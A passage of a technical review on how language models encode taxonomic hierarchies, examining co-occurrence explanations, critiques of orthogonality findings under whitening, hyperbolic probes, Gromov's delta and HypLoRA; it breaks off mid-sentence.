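If the vectors keep all their dimensions, their dot products equal f(*d*). Every vector then has the same length, because its dot product with itself is f(0). The squared distance between two vectors is 2f(0) − 2f(*d*), which is 2.79 for one link, 3.60 for two, 3.84 for three and 3.91 for four. In the Pythagorean embedding, the corresponding squared distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The co-occurrence vectors preserve the order of the distances but place moderately distant and very distant concepts almost equally far apart.

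The matrix also counts *owl* near *bird* exactly as it counts *bird* near *owl*, so phrases such as "owls and other birds" lose the word order that shows which term is more general. Depth still appears in the eigenvectors because concepts near the top are more central. For example, *plant* is within two links of four other concepts, compared with three for *flower*. But in an irregular tree, a concept with many children can be more central than its parent, so centrality is an unreliable guide to generality.

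Real counts vary around the averages, and this noise affects some eigenvectors more than others. Nava and Wyart use the Davis–Kahan theorem, which bounds how far noise can rotate a group of eigenvectors by comparing the size of the noise with the gap between the group's eigenvalues and the rest. In the seven-node tree, the eigenvalue for the plant–animal contrast is 0.76 from its nearest neighbor. The eigenvalues for the two finer contrasts are only 0.07 from that of the fifth eigenvector, which contrasts *organism* with the most specific concepts. Even slight noise could therefore mix the finer contrasts with this difference in depth, so the broad split is the more reliable prediction. WordNet's irregular branching also departs from the theorems' assumptions, and Nava and Wyart treat it as another disturbance.

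### Tests on Wikipedia counts and Gemma 2B

To test the theory on real words, Nava and Wyart extracted regular trees from WordNet, each with 15 concepts on four levels and two children per concept. Only 21 root words had enough descendants, and they sampled up to 5,000 trees from each. For each tree, they compared three tables of dot products: one from the fitted formula, one from the vectors based on Wikipedia counts, and one from Gemma 2B's whitened unembedding vectors.

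Matching eigenvectors one by one would be misleading. When two eigenvalues are equal, as for *flower*–*tree* and *bird*–*fish*, any mixture of the two eigenvectors is an eigenvector too. Nava and Wyart therefore compared the spaces spanned by the *k* strongest eigenvectors:

$$g(k)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(u_i\cdot v_j)^2$$

The *u* are eigenvectors from the words' actual vectors, and the *v* are those from the formula. The score g(*k*) is 1 if the two spaces coincide and averages *k*/15 for a random space, so the chance level for the two strongest eigenvectors is 0.13. Each tree's summary score is the sum of g(*k*) − *k*/15 over all *k*, which is at most 7.

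For trees under *organism* and *cognition*, both the Wikipedia vectors and Gemma's vectors matched the formula substantially better than shuffled vectors did. They also matched it better across the full set of roots. For *organism*, Gemma's strongest eigenvector had the same sign for every word, the second separated plants from animals, and the third and fourth made the finer splits.

The first eigenvector is weak evidence for a hierarchy, since any group of related words could produce one with the same sign throughout. Shuffling words only within a tree controls for this, because it barely changes a nearly constant pattern. The real arrangements still scored higher than these shuffles, including when Nava and Wyart left out the whitening or replaced the exponential formula with a power law. With trees of seven concepts, 144 roots qualified, and most scored above the within-tree shuffle.

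These results are evidence for more than a loose grouping by topic. But the evidence is weaker than the large number of trees suggests, because trees under the same root share many words and the main test had only 21 roots.

### Near-right angles from a two-parameter formula

Park and colleagues started from what adding a concept vector should do and derived that a parent's concept vector is at a right angle to the difference between its child's vector and its own. Nava and Wyart tested whether vectors that were not designed to work this way would also have the right angle. They used the fitted formula to calculate the matrix of dot products between word vectors, kept its top 2,048 eigenvectors and applied Park and colleagues' estimator to the resulting word vectors.

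The cosines between parents and increments clustered near 0, as they did for Gemma's vectors, but with more scatter. They weren't exactly 0, even though the formula contains no noise. When Nava and Wyart replaced the true parents with random concepts, the cosines moved well away from 0.

Plain averages, which the estimator gives when a concept's words vary equally in all directions, reproduce the effect in the seven-node tree. The *animal* vector is the average of the word vectors for *animal*, *bird* and *fish*, and the *bird* vector is the one for the word itself. The formula gives a cosine of −0.04 between the *animal* vector and the increment to *bird*, which is the *bird* vector minus the *animal* vector. If we use *plant* as the parent instead, the cosine is −0.56. The projection of *bird* onto the *animal* average is about as long as the average itself, so subtracting the average leaves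 an increment nearly perpendicular to it. The projection of *bird* onto the *plant* average is close to zero, so subtracting that average leaves an increment that points partly away from it.

Part of this follows from averaging. If we subtract the *animal* average from each of the three word vectors, the dot products of the differences with that average always add up to zero. This holds for any vectors, whether or not they reflect a taxonomy. A model therefore needs less taxonomic structure to produce near-right angles than it might seem.

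This test shows that near-right angles appear when dot products fall with tree distance. It doesn't show that co-occurrence produces those angles, because the hierarchy is part of the input: the formula's two parameters come from Wikipedia counts, but its distances come from WordNet. Nava and Wyart don't report the same test on vectors from the actual counts, which would show whether the angles still appear despite all the cases in which co-occurrence and the taxonomy disagree.

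Still, the near-right angles that Park and colleagues measured can't by themselves show that a model has a mechanism dedicated to hierarchies, because a formula without one also produces them.

### The co-occurrence confound

Taxonomy and co-occurrence are correlated, so it is hard to tell which one a model's vectors follow. The alignment test compares Gemma with a formula based on tree distance. Gemma would pass this test if it had learned co-occurrence counts, but also if it had learned the taxonomy in some other way, such as from sentences that state definitions.

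Cases where co-occurrence and the taxonomy disagree would be more informative. *Bee* and *flower* are far apart in the taxonomy but often appear together, while two rare beetles may be close relatives that few texts mention together. It would support the co-occurrence account if Gemma's vectors placed *bee* closer to *flower* than tree distance predicts, and if many other pairs also departed from the taxonomy in the direction that co-occurrence predicts. Nava and Wyart's theory averages over such departures, and they don't test whether the departures in the co-occurrence counts also appear in Gemma's vectors.

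The same confound affects any experiment that finds WordNet distances in a model's activations. A probe might recover tree distance only because related words appear together. An experiment could control for this by comparing word pairs that appear together equally often but differ in tree distance.

That control would still miss indirect co-occurrence. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied the names of months, which form a circle in many models' vectors. They took a matrix of co-occurrence counts for 25,000 words, deleted the counts for pairs of months, and computed 1,000-dimensional vectors from the rest. The months, excluding *May*, still formed a circle in the right order. Their co-occurrence with other words was enough to recover that order, since *ski* appears more with *December* and *beach*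 more with *August*.

Analogies are similarly robust. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain why word vectors can still complete "man is to woman as king is to queen" after all the word pairs involved have been removed from the text. By the same reasoning, *owl* and *bird* could stay close even if no sentence mentioned both, because both appear near *nest* and *feathers*. So a hierarchy that survived the deletion of every sentence pairing a hypernym with its hyponym wouldn't refute Nava and Wyart. A good control for co-occurrence has to account for how often each word appears with every other word in the vocabulary.

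### From word counts to transformers

The theorems cover vectors computed from word counts, whereas Gemma is a transformer, a many-layered network trained to predict the next token. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) partly connects the two by analyzing a simplified model of this training. It describes concepts as principal components of the training statistics. In this kind of account, two contexts get similar vectors if similar words follow them. For example, "The owl built a" and "The sparrow built a" would get similar vectors because *nest* often follows both.

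*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) points out that this explanation weakens for long contexts. A passage of several hundred words almost never occurs twice, so the training data usually contain only one continuation for it. In theory, a network trained for long enough on such data should place all contexts with different continuations equally far apart, whatever they mean.

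They tested this with small transformers and an artificial language of colors and shapes. An input such as "768, dark red, small circle" always had the answer "red circle", and nothing in the training objective related the eight possible answers to one another. Even so, early in training the networks placed inputs that shared a color or a shape closer together. During 10,000 passes through the data, this structure faded in the larger networks, which approached the equally spaced arrangement.

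Meaningful geometry can therefore arise without shared continuations. This isn't a counterexample to Nava and Wyart, because the counts for individual words remained informative. *Dark red* and *light red*, for example, appeared with the same four answers. But the experiment suggests that the geometry can depend on training time and network size, which a theory based only on counts leaves out. The artificial language also had two independent attributes rather than a hierarchy.

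M* also leaves out context, since it gives *May* one vector for all its uses. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found that when a prompt makes clear that *May* is a month, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer. Nava and Wyart avoid this problem by keeping only unambiguous single-token words. They also tested activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. The match with their formula was above the shuffled baselines but much weaker than for the unembedding vectors. This suggests that word counts explain less about the middle layers than about the fixed vectors, but the test doesn't show how context affects the hierarchy because the words were given without context.

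Evidence from images also suggests that data can supply a hierarchy before a model learns anything. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) tests a condition for hierarchical structure in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Concept vectors made by combining many images approximately satisfied the condition even when CLIP's weights were random, as did vectors made from raw pixels. Both violated it much less often than shuffled data did. CLIP's text vectors acquired the structure only through training. Images of related animals resemble one another, but the spellings of *owl* and *bird* don't indicate that the two are related, so a model has to learn the structure for words from the text around them.

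### Origin and use

Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry may be useful to a model but that its usefulness doesn't cause it to form. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Training rewards a language model for good predictions, and information about which words tend to appear together improves predictions. Co-occurrence counts may therefore shape the geometry because the geometry is useful for prediction, even if no part of training specifically targets hierarchies.

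Later computations may still use geometric structure that comes from word co-occurrence. The circular arrangement of months, for example, can come from seasonal patterns in text and still help a model work out which month is five months after November. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues cite studies in which models use circular structure for this kind of arithmetic. To find out whether a model uses the direction that separates birds from fish, researchers have to change the activation along that direction and see whether the model's answers change.

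## Is the orthogonality more than an effect of whitening and high dimension?

Park and colleagues measured their right angles in a whitened space of 2,048 dimensions. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object that high dimension and whitening produce right angles on their own, so meaningless categories would pass the same tests. They first made this case in two 2024 posts on the online forum LessWrong. Park and colleagues added controls to their paper in response, and these partly confirm the objection.

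### Why unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, because their dot product is the sum of many small terms, about half of them negative, that mostly cancel. In *n* dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random vectors has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√*n*. For Gemma 2B the standard deviation is 0.022, so 95% of random pairs are within about 2.5° of a right angle.

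Trained vectors aren't random, and before whitening they can share large components that keep them far from perpendicular. Whitening shrinks the directions in which the vocabulary varies most, which spreads the vectors out. Golechha and colleagues point out that if a vocabulary has no more tokens than the space has dimensions, whitening can make all the vectors exactly perpendicular.

Gemma 2B has 125 tokens per dimension, so whitening can't make every pair of token vectors orthogonal. But if all the whitened vectors had the same length, their average squared cosine would be about 1/2,048, the same as for random vectors, whatever the words meant. Even then, one pair in 10,000 could have a cosine of 0.5, because those pairs would contribute only about 5% of the sum of squared cosines. Whitening therefore makes most pairs nearly orthogonal, but the rest could still encode a taxonomy.

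### An invented taxonomy that passes the test

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* uses a small example to show how little a right angle can mean. The example is a model with six tokens, *a* to *f*, and six dimensions. After whitening, the six token vectors are perpendicular, and we can scale each to length 1. Suppose we invent a taxonomy in which *a*, *b* and *c* are "bleggs" and *d*, *e* and *f* are "rubes". Bleggs come in three kinds, "lants" (*a*), "nants" (*b*) and "blips" (*c*).

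The post builds the vector for a category by adding up its tokens, so *blegg* is *a* + *b* + *c* and *lant* is *a*. It states that *blegg* is perpendicular to the increment from *blegg* to *lant*. That is wrong for these vectors, because the increment is −*b* − *c* and its dot product with *blegg* is −2.

The example works if we use the average of the tokens instead of the sum:

| Dot product | With sums | With averages |
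|---|---|---|
| *blegg* and *lant* | 1 | 1/3 |
| *blegg* and *blegg* | 3 | 1/3 |
| *blegg* and the increment to *lant* | −2 | 0 |

The average is also what Park and colleagues' theory requires, since they set the squared norm of a concept vector equal to its dot product with each member. The sum has a squared norm of 3 but a dot product of only 1 with *a*, while for the average both are 1/3. (Park and colleagues also subtract the vocabulary's mean vector before whitening. This gives the six vectors cosines of −0.2 instead of 0, but the last entry in the table remains exactly 0.)

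So the objection holds once we repair the example. A made-up taxonomy with no connection to the model's training satisfies the theorem exactly. In a real model the match is only approximate, and Golechha and colleagues expect deviations of order 1/√*n*. A cosine near 0 is therefore informative only if meaningless categories would give a different value.

### Emotions, nonsense and untrained vectors

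Golechha and colleagues also ran Park and colleagues' code on new categories. They had ChatGPT list words for six emotions, including joy and sadness. They also made five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each; the first words in one are *toaster*, *penguin* and *jelly*. In another test, they replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones. The resulting plots resembled those for animals. The words in each nonsense category clustered near a corner of a polytope, just as mammals, birds and fish had.

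A rough calculation shows why unrelated words can form a cluster. Suppose we average the whitened vectors of 100 random words and project the vocabulary onto the result, scaled so that the 100 words should score 1 and all others 0. Because each of the 100 words contributed to the average, they score about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The other words score about 0 with the same spread, so the two groups hardly overlap, although nothing connects the 100 words. Park and colleagues fitted the vectors for their animal plots to the same words they plotted, so the clusters in those plots are weak evidence.

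The triangles and pyramids are even weaker evidence. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and four form a pyramid unless they lie in a plane. In 2,048 dimensions, almost any small set of vectors will form such a shape. Park, the original study's first author, replied that the study's contribution was to give concept vectors a length, which leads naturally to polytopes. Park accepted that words scatter somewhat in practice, although the theory predicts that they gather exactly at the corners.

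A reader commenting on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found a problem with the two-dimensional plots that both sides of the dispute use. In Park and colleagues' plot of animals and mammals, the mammal words help determine both axes, so they should have high values on both. The code also appears to subtract the part of the *mammal* vector that lies along *animal* before drawing the second axis, which would make the axes perpendicular for any pair of concepts.

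Golechha and colleagues also objected to the method's results for emotions. They expected joy words to score below zero along the *sadness* vector, because joy and sadness are opposites, but the scores were close to zero. They took this as a sign that the method makes even opposites look perpendicular, which would also make it hard to steer a model from one emotion to the other.

Park replied that this plot used vectors for *sadness* and for all emotions together, and never estimated one for *joy*. Using the same word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.68 between *sadness* and the difference between *sadness* and *joy*. This is an angle of 47°, not the right angle that the plot's caption claimed. The cosine between *joy* and *sadness* was 0.22, about ten times the typical cosine of two random vectors. A positive cosine isn't necessarily a fault here, because a text that ends "She was overcome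 with" makes both kinds of word more likely, and the two concepts share whatever the model represents about emotions in general.

### Random parents and shuffled vectors

Park agreed that the original experiments did not have enough baselines. The second version of the paper added them for the WordNet hierarchy. In that hierarchy, the cosines between parents and increments are close to 0 for Gemma's real vectors.

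One baseline replaces each true parent with a random concept. The cosines then move away from 0, and Park and colleagues conclude that high dimension alone doesn't explain the right angles. But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, call this contrast largely trivial. If the child is *bird* and the random parent is *furniture*, the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of *furniture* with the increment (*bird* minus *furniture*) is roughly minus the squared length of *furniture*, which isn't zero. If the two vectors are equally long, the cosine is about −0.71.

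The random-parent baseline therefore fails for a reason unrelated to taxonomy. It would also fail in the six-token model, where taking *rube* as the parent of *lant* gives a cosine of −0.5. Nava and Wyart used the same baseline in their test of co-occurrence, where it is equally uninformative.

Another baseline keeps the true parents and children but shuffles the unembedding vectors among the words. A child's set might then contain the vectors of *dog*, *sandwich* and *running*, and its parent's set would contain those three plus *France*, *scientist* and *diamond*. The categories have lost their meaning, but the child's set is still inside the parent's, and the cosines stay close to 0.

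This result confirms a central part of the objection, and Park and colleagues explain it themselves with a short derivation. Treat the shuffled vectors as perpendicular and equally long, with squared length *d*. If the child has *N*ₐ words and the parent has those plus *N*_b others, averaging gives

$$v_{\text{child}}\cdot v_{\text{parent}}=\frac{N_a\,d}{N_a(N_a+N_b)}=\frac{d}{N_a+N_b}=\lVert v_{\text{parent}}\rVert^2$$

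The increment's dot product with the parent is the left side minus the right side, which is 0. In the example, *N*ₐ and *N*_b are both 3, and both sides are *d*/6. The dot product is 0 because the parent's average includes the child's words. The same would be true for any subset of the parent's words, so right angles measured on complete word sets are not evidence that a model represents a taxonomy.

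### Drawing the words separately

Park and colleagues therefore broke the inclusion by estimating each synset's vector from a random 70% of its words, drawn independently for each synset. About 30% of the words used for *bird* are then missing from those used for *animal*. The cosines fall to about −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stay near 0 with the real ones. Successive increments show the same contrast.

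We can check that −0.2 is about what meaningless vectors should give. Let *r* be the number of words in the parent's sample for each word in the child's. With perpendicular vectors of equal length and plain averages, only 70% of the child's words contribute to the dot product, and the cosine is

$$\cos=-\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{r-0.4}}$$

For a parent with two to three times as many words as its child, this value is between −0.24 and −0.19. For a parent 100 times as large, it is only −0.03, which is hard to distinguish from the right angle that the theory predicts. The control therefore has little power when the child supplies only a small share of the parent's vocabulary.

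The real cosines stay near 0 because bird words missing from the *animal* sample still resemble the animal words in it. The earlier success with held-out words depends on the same resemblance, so the two results shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

The theorem about right angles applies only if concept vectors exist in the sense that Park and colleagues define. They exist, at least approximately, for most WordNet synsets, but not for shuffled categories, where a vector fitted to some members doesn't identify the others. The evidence for semantic structure is that the synset vectors generalize to new words, and the right angles add little to that evidence.

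Lee and colleagues argue more generally that a claim about linear representations is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location in it, the definition of the feature and the evaluation data. The choice of data matters here because the same shuffled vectors match the theory on complete word sets but not on separate samples.

### Similar siblings and the role of whitening

Inclusion can't explain the high cosines between siblings such as *bird* and *mammal* in Park and colleagues' heatmaps, because neither sibling's word set contains the other's. After shuffling, only pairs in which one set contains the other remain similar, and the other cosines fall to around 0. Shuffling also preserves any words that two siblings share, so shared words can't explain why the siblings' cosines fall.

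This shows fairly general semantic structure. If all animal words resemble one another, any two groups of animals will have similar vectors. A taxonomy also requires birds to resemble one another more than they resemble other animals, and so on at each level. The heatmaps suggest this nested structure too, but a visual comparison doesn't measure how well the levels separate.

It is less clear whether whitening produces the orthogonality. When Park and colleagues centered Gemma's vectors but didn't whiten them, the cosines between parents and increments moved away from 0. Golechha and colleagues could take this as evidence that whitening produces the right angles, but Park and colleagues expected it, because their theory predicts right angles only under the causal inner product, which whitening approximates.

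Whitening doesn't use WordNet, so it can't group birds with birds unless the original vectors already contain that information, though it can make the information easier or harder to find. Muchane and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders trained on unembedding vectors without whitening learned features with no coherent meaning, judging by the words that activated them most. But Nava and Wyart's alignment test also worked on vectors that they had only centered. So Gemma's vectors contain a hierarchy even without whitening, although the exact right angles depend on whitening.

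### A more decisive control

Even the split-sample control doesn't distinguish a real subcategory from an arbitrary set of animals. Suppose we pick 30 animal words at random and treat them as a child of *animal*. On average, they project onto the *animal* vector as strongly as other animal words do, so the increment is nearly perpendicular to that vector. Leaving some of them out of the *animal* sample changes little, because the remaining animal words resemble them. Park and colleagues' formal definition also allows this case, because any subset qualifies as subordinate.

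A better test would use different words for each step: one group to estimate *animal*, another to estimate *bird*, and a third to check the result. New bird words should project more strongly than new fish words onto the increment from *animal* to *bird*. For a random handful of animals, the increment should have no such advantage with new words. Separate groups would also give the right-angle test more power, as the cosines expected from meaningless vectors show:

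| Parent's words per child's word | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent 70% samples | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| No words in common | −0.58 | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.10 |

The comparison should also include groups whose members share a topic but don't form a single kind. *Whale*, *shark* and *gull* often appear in texts about the sea, but they belong to three different classes of animal. If the increment to "sea animal" worked as well as the increment to *bird* at picking out new members, the geometry would reflect topics at least as much as taxonomy. This is a serious possibility because the near-right angles from Nava and Wyart's co-occurrence formula also pass the split-sample control.

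None of these tests would show that Gemma relies on the hierarchy when it processes text, since they all use its fixed vectors. Changing the activations could show it, but this also needs a control. Moving them along the increment from *animal* to *bird* should shift the model's answers towards what is true of birds, such as having feathers, much more than moving them equally far along the increment from *animal* to a small random group of animals.

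## Do hyperbolic probes find structure that flat probes miss?

Park and colleagues, Xiong, and Nava and Wyart all measured language models with flat tools such as dot products, angles and thresholds. These tools might miss any part of a taxonomy that a model arranges in a curved shape. To look for curvature, some researchers fit a probe that measures distances in hyperbolic space and compare it with a flat probe. Others calculate how closely the distances between a model's vectors resemble distances in a tree.

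### How a Poincaré probe works

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, introduced the Poincaré probe to recover the grammatical trees of sentences. It works as follows:

1. Multiply each word's activation by a matrix to get a shorter vector *v*, with 64 numbers instead of BERT's 768.
2. Keep the direction of *v* but change its length from ‖*v*‖ to tanh ‖*v*‖, which is always below 1. This puts the point inside the Poincaré ball.
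3. Compute the hyperbolic distance between each pair of words.
4. Square this distance and compare it with the number of links between the two words in the grammatical tree. Training adjusts the matrix to make the average difference small.

Chen and colleagues also apply a second matrix inside the ball. They note that it is redundant in theory, because it could be merged with the first, but it makes training more stable.

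For example, suppose two words have perpendicular vectors of length 1. Step 2 places them 0.76 from the center of the ball. In hyperbolic distance, they are then 2 from the center and 3.34 from each other. A flat probe could also place them 2 from the center by doubling both vectors, but they would then be only 2.83 apart. So the two kinds of probe can give the same distances from the center but different distances between branches.

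Squaring the distance in step 4 weakens the theoretical case for this probe. Sarkar's construction uses ordinary hyperbolic distances, and the Pythagorean embedding uses squared distances in flat space. The Poincaré probe uses squared distances in hyperbolic space, so neither argument applies to it directly.

### Grammar and sentiment in BERT

Chen and colleagues tested the probe on BERT and ELMo, an older language model. The table shows the percentage of grammatical links that each probe recovered. It also shows how often a second version of the probe, trained on depth, found the word at the top of the tree.

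| Vectors | Links, flat | Links, Poincaré | Top word, flat | Top word, Poincaré |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, without context | 26.8 | 25.8 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Word position only | 48.9 | 45.7 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 88.4 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 | 90.1 | 91.7 |

The first two rows are controls, because their vectors contain little or no information about grammar. The Poincaré probe didn't recover more links from them than the flat probe, so it wasn't simply better at fitting trees to any vectors. On BERT-base, both probes stopped improving at about 64 dimensions, and the Poincaré probe's lead was largest with fewer dimensions. The Poincaré probe also did relatively well on long sentences. As Chen and colleagues moved its curvature towards zero, its scores approached the flat probe's.

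But the depth results suggest that something other than curvature contributed to the gains. The depth probe uses the squared distance from the center, which is exactly 4‖*v*‖² after step 2. A flat probe that doubles *v* gives the same number, so with equal dimensions the two depth probes can make the same predictions. Yet the Poincaré version found the top word in BERT-base 3.3 percentage points more often, a difference that must come from the training procedure or the number of dimensions. The gain on links was only slightly larger, at 3.9 points.

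In another control with a similar result, they inserted a small recurrent network, which can combine information from neighboring words, before each probe. On ELMo's vectors without context, the share of grammatical links recovered rose from 20.1% to 68.4% with flat distances and from 19.3% to 74.1% with hyperbolic ones. The added network had to learn most of this grammar itself, so hyperbolic distances can make a tree easier to learn even when the original vectors hardly contain it.

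Chen and colleagues classified the sentiment of film reviews by how far each word was from a positive and a negative reference point. At layer 9 of BERT-base, accuracy was 84.9% with hyperbolic distances and 81.7% with flat ones. At layer 10 the scores were 84.2% and 83.5%, a difference of about seven reviews in a test set of 1,067. When they fixed the reference points in advance, the flat probe's accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points and the hyperbolic probe's hardly changed. Two opposite poles don't form much of a hierarchy, so this advantage may be unrelated to tree structure.

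These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because they used early models and didn't involve taxonomies. Chen and colleagues also wrote that they couldn't conclude that BERT's grammatical subspaces are hyperbolic.

### Chains of inference in reasoning models

*Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning*, a short ICLR 2026 workshop paper, compares flat and hyperbolic probes on two newer models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained to write out its reasoning, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is an ordinary chat model. The test material was 1,000 problems from PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles that use is-a statements. In a typical puzzle, every A is a B and every B is a C, and the task is to determine whether a particular A is a C.

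The author's account of the study, *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, gives the details. The puzzles take one to five steps, and the probes had to predict how many steps apart two points in the reasoning were. Both kinds of probe had five dimensions. The study covered eight of the models' 28 layers and used five-fold cross-validation, which tests each probe on puzzles left out of its training. These are the results for the final layer:

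| | Rank correlation, flat | Rank correlation, hyperbolic | Mean error, flat | Mean error, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.488 | 0.967 | 0.562 | 0.090 |
| Qwen | 0.955 | 0.967 | 0.139 | 0.104 |

On DeepSeek, the flat probe's correlation was about 0.97 up to layer 21. It then fell to 0.842 at layer 23, recovered to 0.906 at layer 25 and dropped to 0.488 at the end. The hyperbolic probe stayed above 0.90 throughout. On Qwen, the flat probe didn't deteriorate at any layer.

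The hyperbolic result shows that DeepSeek's final layer still contains information about the order of the steps, although one particular flat probe failed to recover it. The paper goes further, arguing that because both spaces can represent the target perfectly, the model's internal geometry must favor hyperbolic decoding.

However, the target is a chain with no branches, so it doesn't need the extra room that hyperbolic space provides. If these probes work like those of Chen and colleagues, any hyperbolic probe that places the steps on a straight line through the center has an exact flat equivalent. The flat probe's failure could mean that no linear map straightens the chain in DeepSeek's final layer. The hyperbolic distance might then compensate for a bend in the chain, but that wouldn't be evidence of a tree.

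The flat probe's failure could also come from how it was trained. Between layers 25 and 27, the average length of DeepSeek's activations fell by 41%, and their effective number of dimensions fell from 45.5 to 25.8. Settings that work for a flat probe in earlier layers may not suit activations this different. Retuning the probe for the final layer or standardizing the activations first would be an easy way to check. *H-Probes* (2026), for example, reduces activations to their main directions of variation before it fits flat five-dimensional probes to models from the same DeepSeek family.

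The choice of tokens mattered as much as the geometry. In a separate test on DeepSeek's final layer, the hyperbolic probe's correlation was 0.871 on words that mark reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Therefore", but 0.390 on an average over all tokens. This difference of 0.481 is nearly equal to the gap between the flat and hyperbolic probes in the main test.

The author attributes the contrast between the models to reasoning training, since both have the same Qwen2.5 base. But Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hesitation Has a Geometry* that DeepSeek built its model on Qwen2.5-Math, a version specialized for mathematics. The author also notes that both models ran at reduced numerical precision, which may have affected their activations.

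### Two geometries with the same training

Zhang, Ma and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training flat and hyperbolic probes in the same way to order a model's activations by next-token entropy. This entropy is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. Each probe was a small neural network with 128 output dimensions. The hyperbolic probes ordered between 82% and 90% of held-out pairs correctly.

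The geometry mattered when they used the probes to change the activations. Whenever a model was unsure while solving a mathematical problem, their method moved its activation towards a more confident state. The better of two hyperbolic versions raised accuracy in five of six combinations of model and test, by up to 1.8 percentage points. A matching flat probe lowered accuracy on the one model they tested it on.

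One possible reason is that the flat version moves every point in the probe's space in the same direction, while the hyperbolic version moves all points towards one location on the edge of the ball, so the direction depends on the starting point. If that is the reason, the hyperbolic probe could be better for steering without finding any structure that the flat probe missed. The experiment concerns uncertainty, which is a single quantity and not a tree, so it can't establish whether hyperbolic probes find extra structure in taxonomies.

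### Gromov's delta

Probes depend on training, but there is also a measure of tree-likeness that needs none. The mathematician Mikhael Gromov introduced it in 1987. For any four points *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, we divide them into two pairs in each of the three possible ways and add up the distances within the pairs:

$$d(a,b)+d(c,d),\qquad d(a,c)+d(b,d),\qquad d(a,d)+d(b,c)$$

Delta (δ) is half the difference between the largest sum and the second largest. For a whole space, it is the largest value that any four points give. In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal, so δ is 0. To compare spaces of different sizes, researchers divide by the diameter, the largest distance between any two points. Three examples show how this works, using the relative value 2δ/diameter:

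| Four points | The three sums | δ | Relative δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *flower*, *tree*, *bird*, *fish* in the seven-node taxonomy | 4, 8, 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Corners of a flat square with sides of 1 | 2, 2, 2.83 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Four points that are all 1 apart | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |

Yang, B B and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, measured the relative δ of the input embeddings of four models. They calculated it for each prompt from the ordinary flat distances between its tokens, then averaged it over the prompts in each of four sets of arithmetic problems. The averages were 0.06 to 0.08 for LLaMA3-8B, 0.08 to 0.10 for two older LLaMA models and 0.11 to 0.12 for Gemma-7B. For comparison, they give values of 0 for a tree, 0.62 for random graphs and 0.99 for a sphere. They conclude that the embeddings have a strong tree-like structure.

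The last row of the table shows why this doesn't follow. Equally spaced points have a δ of 0, just as a tree does, because they form a tree in which every point connects directly to one central node, with no intermediate categories. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost equally spaced, so they have a low δ too.

Random vectors with many dimensions also have a low relative δ. If the coordinates are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, distances in 4,096 dimensions average about 90.5, with a standard deviation of only 1. Among 1,000 random sets of four points, the biggest gap between the two largest sums is typically about 4. Dividing this by a diameter of about 94 gives a relative δ of 0.04, and checking more sets would give a slightly higher value. LLaMA3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so its relative δ of 0.06 to 0.08 is not much different from what random vectors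 would give. Random vectors with the same number of dimensions as the model's own, and the same variance in each direction, would be a better baseline than spheres and random graphs.

δ also can't show that a tree matches WordNet, because it doesn't depend on which vector belongs to which word. The within-tree shuffle that Nava and Wyart use as a baseline preserves every similarity between the vectors, so it would leave δ unchanged even though the vectors would no longer match the taxonomy.

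Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, extended the measurement to every layer of ten models, with 818,904 measurements in total. They report values near 1 in the middle layers and mostly between 0.4 and 0.7 in the final layer, and conclude that models become more tree-like towards the end. But these numbers can't be right under their formula, δ divided by the diameter, because for flat distances this ratio is never higher than 0.29, the value for a square. Until someone finds the error, we can't use the study to judge how tree-like the layers are.

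### What HypLoRA changes

The first of these studies also proposes HypLoRA, a hyperbolic version of a common method for adapting a trained model to a new task. The standard method, LoRA, leaves a layer's large weight matrix *W* fixed and learns two small matrices, *A* and *B*. For an input *x*, the layer then outputs *Wx* + *BAx*. HypLoRA computes the added term differently:

1. Map *x* from flat space into the Lorentz model of hyperbolic space.
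2. Multiply every coordinate except *x*₀ by *BA*, and recalculate *x*₀ so that the point stays on the surface.
3. Map the result back to flat space and add it to *Wx*.

HypLoRA usually did better than LoRA with the same number of trainable parameters. Average accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 80.8% to 88.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 71.9% to 74.2% for LLaMA3-8B, but only from 43.7% to 44.4% for LLaMA-7B. On the easiest of the four arithmetic tests, HypLoRA did worse than LoRA for five of the six models. On commonsense questions, its average accuracy was 1.8 to 4.0 points higher than LoRA's for the three models tested.

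We can work out what the detour through hyperbolic space does. With the standard maps and a curvature of −1, the added term has the same direction as *BAx*, but its length is

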